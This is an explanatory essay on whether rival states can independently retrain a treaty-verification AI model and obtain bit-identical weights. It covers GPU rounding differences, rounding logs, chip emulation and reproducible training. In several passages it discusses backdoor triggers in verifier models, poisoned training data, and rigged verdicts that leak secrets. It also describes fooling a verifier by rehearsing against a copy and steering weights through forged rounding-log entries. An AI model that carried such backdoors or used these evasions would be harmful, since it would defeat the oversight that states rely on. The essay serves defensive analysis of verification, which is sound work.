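# Can Two Rival States Retrain the Same AI Verifier and Get Matching Weights?

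## The proposal: two states retrain one verifier and compare the weights

Treaty verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. In arms control, this has mostly been done with inspectors, satellites and measuring instruments, and a recurring difficulty is that states often have good reason to keep the decisive evidence secret. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nuclear negotiations and found that negotiators were under pressure both to make the checks effective and to protect state and commercial secrets. Here, the host is the state whose secrets are at stake, and the inspector is the state that relies on the result. Under a mutual treaty, each state has both roles.

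An AI model may offer a way round this. Suppose a treaty bans work on biological weapons, and the evidence is several million pages of the host's laboratory records. No host will hand those pages to a rival, but it might let an AI model, called a verifier, process them on a sealed machine, provided that the machine can output only "compliant" or "violation". The idea has some political support. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats this pledge as a political opening more than a worked-out plan.

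The hard part is making a verifier that everyone can trust, because each state has to believe that the other has not tampered with it. One proposal is that both states train the verifier separately, using the same data, code and random starting number, and then check that the two sets of weights are identical down to the last bit.

### A go-between that outputs only a verdict

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for using a model as a go-between. The seven researchers, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, call their design a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree beforehand on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For example, two people who want to know who is richer without disclosing how much they have could agree on Google's open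 Gemma model, a one-line question, two whole numbers as the only permitted input, and the words "first" and "second" as the only permitted output.

The design needs three properties. The model must retain nothing from one use to the next. Users must be able to check that information flows along fixed paths and that the right model and prompt are in place. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues say all three are only partially achievable at present.

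In their example closest to a treaty, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores user data insecurely. The regulator and company agree on a model and a prompt, the model gets access to the company's code and database, and it may output only YES or NO. The verifier works the same way, with an inspector in place of the regulator and a host in place of the company.

Cryptographers can already do some of this without any go-between. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs while revealing nothing else, and its guarantees rest on mathematics. But someone has to write the question as a circuit of logical operations first, and nobody knows how to write "do these records show weapons work?" as a circuit. The price of using a model instead is that the guarantees become heuristic. (They can also be bad. When Shumailov and colleagues asked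 Gemini 1.5 Flash to check proposed three-colourings of a thousand random graphs, it was right 35% of the time. That was a small model of 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.)

Duddu and He (2026) built a working version in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, running language models inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off regions of a processor that can sign a statement of what code they are running. Their set-up requires every party to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Two hospitals could reasonably accept that requirement, but both firms are American, so requiring China to trust them in an arrangement with the United States leaves much of the problem unsolved.

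The 2025 design contains an even bigger assumption: that somebody has already vetted the model and found it free of backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions known to whoever planted it, and the input that sets it off is the trigger. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, thought that testing would take care of the vetting, since both parties can take the model into their own labs and test it "a gazillion times". (He also called the whole idea mostly science fiction, as of March 2025.)

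Testing tells a state a lot about how the verifier handles ordinary evidence but very little about whether it has a trigger. If the trigger is a string of twenty random letters in a file header, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ candidates, and no lab will find the right one by chance. Weapons inspectors had this worry long before language models. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warned that performance tests will not detect a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment work correctly under test and give altered results in real use.

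### Two worries from warhead inspection

Tolk was writing about radiation detectors. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the raw readings would reveal the warhead's design. Engineers therefore surround the detector with an information barrier, which is hardware, software and procedures that output only yes or no answers to agreed questions, such as whether the mass of plutonium exceeds a threshold.

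Such a device has to satisfy both an inspector and a host, who have opposite fears. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) gives the standard terms for addressing them. Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the item. Certification is how the host satisfies itself that the device will not release anything secret. Either is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each party wants to be the last to examine the device in private.

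Their solution is to design the device jointly and build several identical copies. The host certifies all of them, then the inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes another home to dismantle. Neither side may include a "black box", meaning any element that the other does not fully understand. The United Kingdom and Norway began jointly building one such device, an information barrier, in 2007, according to the UK government (2010). The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, never agreed on a chip design that both could trust despite decades of talks, as *If you can't trust then verify* recounts, because each feared that the other's spies would secretly add something to it.

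A verifier raises both concerns. Authentication matters because the inspector must know that "compliant" means compliant. Certification matters even though a one-word verdict carries only one bit, because a rigged verifier could use that bit to answer a different question. For example, it could output "violation" whenever the records mention a particular secret programme. The inspector would then learn about the programme while the host denied any violation. The host also fears that a rigged verifier will accuse it falsely.

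### Why neither state accepts the other's model

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, its weights. The program combines the input with the weights by multiplying and adding, and the weights determine what comes out. Training is the search for good weights. It starts from random ones, runs a small batch of examples through the program, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

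$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after step $t$, $g_t$ (the gradient) lists how fast the error would grow as each weight increased, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Real training runs use more elaborate versions of this rule, and a long run repeats the step hundreds of thousands of times. The model is first pretrained on a large amount of text. Post-training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then makes it useful for a task like reading laboratory records.

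Nobody writes the weights. They determine behaviour but are largely opaque to people, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in their draft of an international agreement on AI. This makes them harder to check than ordinary software. An article in Lawfare argues for code over human inspectors because all parties can inspect code down to the byte. But a state can inspect every byte of a verifier's weights and still not know whether they contain a trigger. Under the Los Alamos rule, the whole of a verifier trained by one party therefore counts as a black box.

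So an inspector will not accept a verifier that the host trained, because the host could have taught it to clear the host. The host will not accept one that the inspector trained, for the reasons above. The researcher Carl Shulman described a commercial version of this problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If ChatGPT recommends a regulation that favours OpenAI, the listener has grounds to doubt the advice. If a neutral country trained the verifier, both states would have to trust that country's staff to resist two intelligence services. It would also depart from how states usually verify bilateral agreements. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted the verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that the parties inspect each other directly in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. Retraining suits states with that preference because each does the work itself.

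### The procedure

Training involves many random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A computer makes these choices using a routine that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same stream. In theory, training is therefore a function, $W = T(D, C, s)$, in which the same data $D$, code $C$ and seed $s$ always produce the same final weights $W$. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

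The procedure goes like this.

1. **Agree and freeze.** The states settle the training data, the code, the settings (size of model, size of batch, number of steps) and the versions of all supporting software. They record a hash of every file, so that neither can swap one later.
2. **Draw the seed.** They do this after the freeze, by a method that neither can steer, since whoever picks the seed may be able to use it to plant a backdoor.
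3. **Train separately.** Each state runs the whole of the training, post-training included, on its own chips, in its own buildings, with its own staff.
4. **Exchange hashes.** Each hashes its final weights and sends the result to the other. Both can first lodge a sealed commitment, so that the slower state cannot just copy the faster one's answer.
5. **Compare.** If the hashes agree, the two sets of weights are the same in every bit, which is a bitwise match. If they disagree, the states can go back through hashes saved along the way, find the first step at which the runs diverged, and replay it, i.e. run that step again to see which recorded result comes out.

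Each state already trusts the copy of the verifier that it trained at home, at least as far as it trusts its own machines and people. A match shows that the rival's copy is the same file. When the host then installs a verifier on the inspection machine, the inspector can hash the installed file and compare the result with the hash from its own run, so it doesn't matter who supplied the file. A state that skips the training and copies its rival's hash mostly hurts itself, because it has no copy of its own to trust. Tolk lists a similar check for detectors, a cryptographic test that the installed software matches a trusted copy. Retraining lets each rival make its own trusted copy of a verifier that neither can inspect.

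The inspection machine needs separate, conventional authentication and certification to establish that it computes the hash correctly, runs the model as installed and releases nothing else.

Another drawback is that both states end up holding the full weights. Shumailov and colleagues note that open models let an adversary construct misleading inputs offline. A host with a perfect copy of the verifier can alter the records, run the copy, and repeat until the verdict is "compliant". A secret verifier would be harder to fool in this way, but at least one of the two states could not have trained it.

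### What the treaty literature offers

No published proposal appears to have two states each retrain a whole verifier and compare the weights, but each part of the idea has been published in work with other aims.

The most direct treatment of AI-based inspection in general is Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They imagine rivals jointly building an "evaluations bot", a mutually trusted system that would test one state's secret AI models and report only the outcome. They write that the viability of such approaches depends on whether the systems can be made "competent, trustworthy, and robust to adversaries". They rate feasibility as medium and guess that development would take one to four years, but caution that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy and that models would need better resistance to jailbreaks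 (inputs crafted to make a model break its rules). The paper does not explain how the rivals would come to trust the bot. Retraining could partly address this, but it helps only with trustworthiness. It does nothing for competence, and it seems to make robustness somewhat worse because the host can rehearse against the verifier.

The idea of retraining a model to check someone else's training is older than this proposal. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a developer who records the initial weights, the settings and hashes of the data, and signs a single hash that covers all of it. Another party can later rerun the training and check whether it produces the same model. Yonadav Shavit extended the idea to treaties between states in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), where a developer reports hashed records of its training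 runs, and a cluster of chips that both sides trust approximately reproduces segments of those runs. Scher and Thiergart also suggest rerunning parts of a training run and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with that of the model in use.

These schemes all check a model that one side wants to keep secret, which is why Shavit needs the trusted cluster. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A jointly specified verifier doesn't need it, because the two states share the data and code and each can rerun everything at home. The procedure therefore seems to avoid the most awkward piece of hardware in the earlier proposals, which is probably the best argument for it.

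Other proposals come close. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that the two countries might want to check, including that training is proceeding on agreed code and data. A commentary from LawAI describes a joint US–Chinese laboratory that would start from one base model and fine-tune a version for each country. The two countries would train together, so there would be no independent second run to compare against.

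### Three claims that a match might support

Suppose that the two hashes agree. It is tempting to draw three conclusions at once, and they need quite different evidence.

A match is very good evidence that both states ran the same computation. Two independent runs that differed in any way that mattered would have almost no chance of producing the same billions of weights. A match also rules out the possibility that one state secretly added its own training, such as a few thousand examples that teach the verifier to respond to a trigger, and passed the result off as the agreed model.

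A match is much weaker evidence that the computation was the one the states meant to run. If the agreed code contains a trap that one state wrote and the other missed, both will run it and get the same compromised weights. A trap in the compiler, the program that translates human-readable code into instructions for a chip, would have the same effect if both states use the same compiler. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a broader version of this problem as open: how to detect code and data built to fool a check that works by rerunning a program.

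Matching weights give the states no further evidence that the model is safe to rely on. Even if the code is clean, the data could contain a few hundred documents that one side planted. The verifier could also be bad at recognising weapons work without anyone having cheated. In either case, the two sets of weights could still match perfectly.

A mismatch is easy to misread too. The formula $W = T(D, C, s)$ leaves out the hardware, and different kinds of chip can round the same sums differently, so two honest states could follow every step above and still get different hashes.

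## Why chips disagree: the rounding-log and Hawkeye experiments

Nearly all the numbers in a neural network are floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. Each has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of digits. FP16, a 16-bit format, stores ten binary digits after the leading 1, and FP32, a 32-bit format, stores 23. The exact result of an addition or multiplication often needs more digits than that, so the chip rounds it to a number that fits. Larger numbers are spaced further apart. FP16 values just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, while values near 65,504, the largest in the format, are 32 apart.

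Because chips round the result of each addition, the order of addition can change a sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16. If the chip works from the left, the two large numbers cancel and the total is 1. If it starts with the last two, it gets −65,503, which FP16 cannot hold and which rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0. Every addition follows the rounding rule exactly in both cases, so neither answer is a malfunction.

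Training is mostly matrix multiplication, and every entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum of this kind. If two chips round one sum differently, some weight ends up with a different last bit, the next training step starts from that weight, and the two runs drift apart. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) recounts Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

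Two states that use different types of chip need bitwise reproducibility, which means producing identical bits on different kinds of hardware. Determinism isn't enough for their runs to match, because it only means getting the same result each time on the same machine and software.

### Four products, two answers

Most of the arithmetic in training runs on special circuits for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. Badash and colleagues show how these can differ with a sum of four products:

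$$65504 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 0.001 \;-\; 65504 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 0.001$$

The right answer is 0.002. They report that an NVIDIA L40S gives 0 and an NVIDIA A100 gives 0.0020.

A tensor core adds the products together rather than one by one. It lines them up with the largest and cuts off any digits that extend past the end of its adder. The largest product here has its leading digit in the 2¹⁵ place. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found by experiment that the L40S keeps 24 binary places below the leading one, so the smallest amount it can register next to 65,504 is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that, so it becomes 0. The large products then cancel, and the total is 0. An H100 keeps 25 places, so it can register amounts down to about 0.00098. Each 0.001 is cut to 0.00098, and the total is 0.00195, or 0.0020 to four decimal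 places.

Khattak and Mikaitis found that the A100 and the L40S treat FP16 identically, which conflicts with the published example, and Badash and colleagues' own recovered model of the A100 also gives 0. The 0.0020 may well have come from an H100, or from code that added the products in another order. The effect is still real. The last column of this table is calculated by applying the published models of each chip to the four products. The NVIDIA models come from Khattak and Mikaitis, and the AMD models come from *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026).

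| Chip | Binary places kept below the leading one | Products added at once (FP16) | Sum of the four products |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 25 | 16 | 0.00195 |
| AMD MI100 | all of them | 4 | 0.00200 |

### Where the differences come from

The order in which numbers are added is the main source of disagreement, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026). To add a thousand numbers, a GPU splits them among many threads. Each thread adds up its share, small groups of threads (32 on NVIDIA chips) combine their subtotals, and then the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads changes which numbers share a subtotal, and this changes the rounding. Software libraries choose these arrangements for speed, and the fastest choice varies from chip to chip.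 NVIDIA warns that a function in one of its libraries may not give bit-identical results for the same inputs on a different chip architecture or with a different number of threads.

A fixed arrangement keeps the order of additions the same every time, but parallel scheduling can change it from run to run. Some programs let each thread add its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes, which is called an atomic addition. The order then depends on which thread finishes first, and that depends on memory delays, clock speed and even heat. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested language models as they processed prompts and found that atomic additions were the only real source of nondeterminism. Without them, the same type of chip with the same software and batch size gave the same bits every time, even on A100s rented from two different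 companies. Training is more exposed because the code that computes gradients can use atomic additions in several places, although deterministic replacements exist.

Software can also cause large differences. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software on A100s, the model's internal values differed by 1 to 5%. The states therefore have to freeze the supporting software along with the training code.

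Internal precision explains the four-product example. It can also make a total depend on which factors gave a product, even when the product's value is the same. Khattak and Mikaitis found that on the V100, a product of 2.25 can lead to a different total when it comes from 1.5 × 1.5 than when it comes from 1 × 2.25. The chip puts the leading digit in a different position in the two cases, so it cuts off the small terms at a different point.

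Chips also differ in how they handle very small numbers. Below about 0.00006, FP16 has no smaller exponents left, so it stores numbers with fewer significant digits. These numbers are called subnormal. AMD's MI100 uses them unchanged, while its successors, the MI210 and MI250, treat them as zero. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software control cannot make the matrix circuits of different devices agree. A programmer can avoid those circuits, but only by giving up much of the GPU's speed.

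### Copying the other side's rounding

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to get matching weights from different GPUs. Their setting is commercial. A client pays a company, the trainer, to train a model, and later asks an auditor to rerun the training and compare the weights. (A cryptographic proof of correct training would make the rerun unnecessary, but the best system they could compare with needed 22 minutes to prove one step of a small image model. Their own method took about 6 seconds for the same job.)

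Both parties start by computing in the 64-bit format FP64 and rounding the output of every layer to the less precise FP32. Differences between chips first appear in the last few digits of FP64, so the rounding nearly always removes them.

It isn't enough for the two parties' rounded values to match nearly always. If both rounded to whole numbers, and the trainer's chip produced 2.4999 where the auditor's produced 2.5001, the trainer would get 2 and the auditor 3. Rounding would have turned a difference of 0.0002 into a difference of 1. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded each value, and the auditor copies its choice.

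Copying every rounding choice would cause new errors. If the trainer has 3.0001 and the auditor has 2.9999, the trainer should round down to 3 and the auditor should round up to 3. An auditor that copied "down" would get 2. So the trainer logs "up" or "down" only when its value is more than a set threshold away from the number it is rounding to, and otherwise logs "ignore". A threshold of just over a quarter of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers was enough for the usual operations.

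Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti) on two tasks. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch for 100 passes over 50,000 small images. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens (word pieces) of Shakespeare. Ordinary training gave different weights on different GPU types, and so did FP64 training with rounding but no log. Adding the log made the two parties' weights match exactly in every pairing.

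They also had to make the random numbers match across chips. PyTorch, the software they used, splits large random draws across parallel threads, and the split depends on the chip. With the same seed, five GPU types agreed on draws of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 one of them produced different numbers. They fixed this by splitting large draws into pieces of 40,960 or fewer. Two states that agreed on a seed but overlooked this would get different weights even if their chips computed every sum identically.

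The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it did without rounding and logging, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. (These ratios may leave out the cost of FP64 itself, which is far slower than FP32 on many GPUs.)

The size of the log is a bigger problem than the time. One step of the ResNet-50 run produced about 456 million entries, which compressed to 96 MB. The log for the whole run would take up about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights fit in 92 MB. One GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens and produced a 20 MB log, or about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would produce a 39-petabyte log, even for a model the size of GPT-2. The auditor needs almost none of these entries, since it made an average of only 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 and about 21 for GPT-2, but nobody can predict which entries it will need.

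*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) favors fixing the order of operations in advance and raises two further objections to this method. Nothing guarantees that the differences between chips stay within the extra digits. The method also needs more precision than the finished model has, so it loses the memory savings and speed of 16-bit training.

### How much freedom the log gives its writer

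Because the auditor follows a rounding log written by the trainer, a dishonest trainer has an opportunity to cheat. Wherever the auditor's value is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer can log either direction and the auditor will round that way. With $n$ such values, the trainer can choose from up to $2^n$ models. Srivastava and colleagues recognise this, but argue that the trainer has little room to cheat because corrections are so rare and every model it could choose still comes from the agreed data and settings.

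Twenty-five corrections per step is indeed few, but there are a lot of steps. With 50,000 pictures in batches of 64, the ResNet-50 run has 782 steps per pass, and it makes 100 passes:

$$782 \times 100 \times 25 = 1{,}955{,}000$$

That is almost two million yes-or-no choices, which allow $2^{1{,}955{,}000}$ combinations, a number with nearly 590,000 digits. The real total is probably higher, because the 25 counts only the values on which two honest chips happened to disagree, and an auditor must also tolerate values that came close to disagreeing. So the small number of corrections per step gives no protection over a whole run.

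Having these choices doesn't mean the trainer can plant anything it likes. Each choice moves one number by the smallest step that FP32 allows, roughly one part in ten million, and the trainer generally can't tell how a choice will affect the final model without running the rest of the training. If it ran the whole training a million times and kept the result it liked best, it would have exploited the equivalent of only 20 choices, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. The trainer also can't reach most models, because specifying 23 million weights of 32 bits each takes about 736 million bits, and two million choices supply only two million.

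A cleverer trainer could work out at each step which roundings push the weights slightly towards its goal. Whether two million such pushes could add up to a backdoor is an open question. Srivastava and colleagues didn't try to build this attack, and they list log manipulation as future work.

They offer a second argument, based on how far models drift. Models trained on different GPU types ended up 1.1 apart on average, measured as straight-line distance between their weights, while models trained on the same data in different orders ended up 133 apart. They reason that a client who would accept any order of the data should also accept any model the trainer could reach through rounding. But the 1.1 comes from accidental differences, so it is weak evidence about what somebody could do on purpose. A client also shouldn't accept just any order if the trainer gets to pick it, for the same reason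 that neither state should get to pick the seed.

The security argument depends on the auditor copying the log only when its own value is near a rounding boundary, but the published auditing rule doesn't check for this. If the auditor's value would round up and the log entry is "down", the auditor rounds down, even if its value is 2.8 and the boundary is at 2.5. A trainer willing to forge entries could therefore have hundreds of millions of choices per step instead of 25. An easy fix is for the auditor to reject any entry that overrules a value farther from the boundary than differences between chips can explain.

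Coarser rounding would leave the trainer less room. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped the last six binary digits of FP32, the auditor needed no corrections in either task, and they saw no change in accuracy, though training took longer. If that held up over a whole run, the states could do without the log, but a short test would miss a rate as low as one correction per 10,000 steps. At that rate, the ResNet-50 run would still need about eight corrections, and missing a single one can ruin a bitwise match.

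Under a treaty, either the host or the inspector would have to write the log, and the other would have to worry about those two million choices. Retraining was meant to remove the need for trust. Relying on the other side's log still requires some, though much less than accepting a rival's finished model.

### Recovering a chip's hidden arithmetic

Two of the three people behind the rounding log also helped develop Hawkeye, which needs no log. The trainer uses its GPU as normal, and the auditor imitates that GPU bit for bit on an ordinary processor (a CPU). The chip's arithmetic determines how every sum inside a tensor core rounds, so the trainer has no rounding decisions to report. The trainer could still try different chips and software versions until it got a result it liked, but the states can prevent this by agreeing on the chip and software version before they draw the seed.

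NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of how its tensor cores round. Badash and colleagues worked them out by feeding the cores 16-by-16 matrices, with values chosen so that different designs would give different answers.

Hawkeye found the order of addition by giving one group of products huge values that cancel out and everything else tiny values. If the chip finishes adding that group before it adds anything else, the huge values cancel and the tiny ones remain in the result. If it adds a tiny value too early, that value disappears, as the 0.001 did in the four-product example. Hawkeye repeated this test for every possible group. Ampere chips, such as the A100, add the running total and the first eight products in one step, then add the other eight. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all sixteen at once.

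Hawkeye measured the internal precision by adding 1, −1 and $2^{-c}$ and raising $c$ until the result became 0. The smallest value that survived was $2^{-24}$ on Ampere and $2^{-25}$ on Hopper. Other tests showed that both generations cut off surplus digits, whereas the usual standard rounds to the nearest number, and that they adjust the exponent only after finishing a sum. Hawkeye also tested subnormal numbers and sums that briefly grow too large. In BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 but fewer digits, the products 2¹²⁸ and −2¹²⁸ cancel correctly within a sum, even though neither fits in FP32.

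The resulting simulators cover the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations (the L40S belongs to Ada Lovelace) and the formats FP16, BF16 and FP8. Badash and colleagues report complete success in reproducing products of 4096 by 4096 matrices. In their detailed results, all 100,000 random products of 16 by 16 matrices matched in every bit.

Random tests can still miss rare cases. Khattak and Mikaitis note that even one short FP8 sum has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, and they found an unexpected behaviour at the very bottom of the FP32 range after a user reported a mismatch. If a simulator gets such a case wrong, the most likely result is a false alarm, in which an honest run appears not to match. The states could resolve the alarm by replaying the step on the actual type of chip.

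### From one multiplication to a training run

Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication, and only on NVIDIA chips. Badash and colleagues haven't yet built it into a complete model. They note that attention (the operation a language model uses to relate words to one another) and training spread across many machines both need further reverse engineering.

Other researchers have filled in some of this. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the matrix circuits of ten NVIDIA and AMD GPU architectures, and Khattak and colleagues matched the outputs of three AMD generations on 10 million sets of random inputs. The auditor must also know how the software splits a large multiplication into small ones, but NVIDIA keeps the code of its main library, cuBLAS, closed. Yang and colleagues inferred the library's method from the outside and wrote their own version, which matched cuBLAS bit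 for bit on the H100 and two newer chips, except for one bug in cuBLAS.

Cankaya, working with agreements between rival nations in mind, has gone furthest towards imitating a whole model. Cankaya's CPU program reproduced, bit for bit, the calculations of Qwen 3 4B, a language model with about four billion weights, as it processed a text. To do this, the program copied the approximations that NVIDIA chips use for exponentials and square roots, in one case with a 4-gigabyte table of every possible answer. In a test of the attention layers, none of 71 million intermediate values differed. The program doesn't compute gradients, so it can check what a finished model does but not how it was trained.

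Hawkeye's speed is a harder limit. On an Apple M4 Pro, it took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4096 by 4096 matrices. An A100 at its advertised peak would need less than half a millisecond, so Hawkeye's imitation is roughly 100,000 times slower. Badash and colleagues answer that an auditor has to reproduce a computation only once, and that faster versions are possible.

That is a fair answer for a single disputed step. If the step passes a million tokens through a model with a billion weights, one such CPU would take about 25 days to compute it, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. A thousand CPUs would take a little over half an hour, but a full run of a million steps would take them about 70 years.

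Emulation could therefore let one state spot-check another's training, but it can't give each state a verifier it trained itself. For that, both states need to get identical bits at close to normal GPU speed. The most direct way is to fix the order of every operation in advance, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) did for parts of a language model on three NVIDIA generations and *OPEN-1B* (2026) did for an entire pretraining run.

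## Open-1B: a full training run that can be reproduced bit for bit

Open-1B is a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The company Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs, and designed the run so that different kinds of hardware would produce identical bits. Gensyn released the model in September 2026 with its training data, training code, a hash for every step, and a program for rerunning any step on an ordinary computer. Of all published training runs, this one seems closest to what the two states would have to do.

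Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* is about a weakness of open models in general, not treaties. Even if a developer publishes a model's weights, data and recipe, someone who retrains it on other chips can't tell whether rounding alone made the weights differ or whether the developer also used undisclosed data. A state whose hash doesn't match its rival's has the same problem.

### From one GPU to 48

The arithmetic in Open-1B runs on RepOps (reproducible operators), a library that Arun and colleagues introduced in the 2025 Verde paper. They extended the approach of RepDL, an earlier Microsoft library, to modern language models.

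When the RepOps library multiplies two matrices, it does the additions within each entry of the product one after another, because they need a fixed order. It does everything else in parallel. No entry depends on any other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once, in any order, without changing a single bit.

The 2025 version worked only on a single GPU and only in FP32, because GPUs follow the common standard for floating-point arithmetic more consistently in FP32 than in 16-bit formats. Large training runs need many GPUs, and they mostly use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. For Open-1B, Gensyn had to extend the fixed order to a whole cluster and to smaller number formats. It also had to resolve several other differences that make chips produce different results.

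### Rounding once or twice

The fixed order covers every sum in the model, including those that compute the error and the gradients. But two chips that add in the same order can still get different results for $a \times b + c$, because some instructions round only the final result, while others round both the product and the sum.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant decimal digits and has to compute 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the chip rounds only the final result, it gets 0.0001, but if it rounds the product first, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. Compilers pick whichever method is faster, which varies by chip. In Open-1B, RepOps always rounds both the product and the final result.

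Rounding twice and rounding once give different results, but neither is better. Gensyn's documentation for a related product that also uses RepOps describes the opposite rule, with the single-rounding instruction in every sum. It also lists several releases that changed the product's results at the bit level. An agreement to "train with RepOps" would therefore be too vague. The states would need to agree on one exact version, or a routine update could make their runs fail to match even if both were honest.

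### Tiny numbers and random numbers

Apple's GPUs treat subnormal (very small) numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps sets them to zero on every device. Gensyn generally copies the least capable supported device, so adding a new kind of chip could change the arithmetic on all the others. The states would therefore have to agree on which chips to use before freezing the code.

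The rounding-log experiments ran into trouble with large random draws even on NVIDIA chips alone, and other chip makers supply different generators altogether. Open-1B avoids both problems by drawing its starting weights with a counter-based generator, which computes each random number directly from the seed $s$ and the number's position $i$:

$$r_i = f(s, i)$$

The generator computes each random number from its position in the sequence, without using earlier draws. A chip that starts at position five million therefore gets the same number there as one that started at the beginning, however each chip divides the work. Gensyn also left out dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a model during training, so the order of the data is the only other random choice.

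### A data order that ignores the size of the cluster

Training software usually gives each GPU its own share of the data to shuffle. If one state used 48 GPUs and the other used 64, their batches would contain different examples, and their weights would differ after the first step.

Open-1B instead defines a single stream of text before assigning any of it to a GPU. The seed determines which of four sources (general web pages, educational web pages, code, or science and mathematics) supplies the next document, as well as the order of files within each source and of documents within each file. The program joins the documents and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, so that the model can read 4,096 tokens and predict the one that follows each of them. In a cluster of $R$ GPUs, window $m$ goes to GPU number $m \bmod R$. Changing $R$ changes which GPU loads a window but not what the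 window contains or which step uses it.

Small details can prevent two runs from matching bit for bit. Python's built-in hash function gives different results each time a program starts, so a program that used it to shuffle the files would put them in a new order on every run. Gensyn used SHA-256 for the shuffle instead.

### Adding up gradients between machines

In a typical Open-1B step, the model processes 1,152 windows. Each of the 48 GPUs handles 24 of them, four at a time, and the cluster then combines the 48 gradients into one. NCCL, NVIDIA's standard software for this, picks an order of addition to suit the cluster. When Gensyn redid part of this sum on a single device, the result was within about one part in a hundred billion of NCCL's but didn't match it exactly.

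Gensyn replaced this with a fixed sequence. Each GPU adds up its own six groups of four windows. The GPUs came in six machines of eight, and within each machine the program adds the eight gradients in order of GPU number. It then combines the six machines' totals, $M_1$ to $M_6$, in pairs:

$$\big((M_1 + M_2) + (M_3 + M_4)\big) + (M_5 + M_6)$$

Open-1B needed a rule even for the final average, which involves dividing by six. An ordinary processor does the division, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of one sixth. The results can differ in the last digit, so Open-1B always multiplies by the rounded value.

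This sequence matches the layout of Gensyn's cluster, which had six machines with eight GPUs each. A state with a different cluster could still get matching weights, but its software would have to group and add the gradients as if it had the same layout. Gensyn's replay program already does this on one device by working through 48 simulated GPUs in turn.

Exact agreement also ensures that both states make the same yes-or-no decisions during training. Open-1B's training program skips five updates if the gradient's overall size exceeds 5, which happened twice in the whole run. If the two states' gradients differed slightly, one state might measure 4.9999 and continue while the other measured 5.0001 and skipped five updates.

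### Whole numbers don't need rounding

Open-1B avoids some of the rounding differences between GPUs' matrix circuits by using integers. In most of its layers, the program converts the weights and inputs to 8-bit integers. The matrix circuits then multiply these and add up the products as 32-bit integers.

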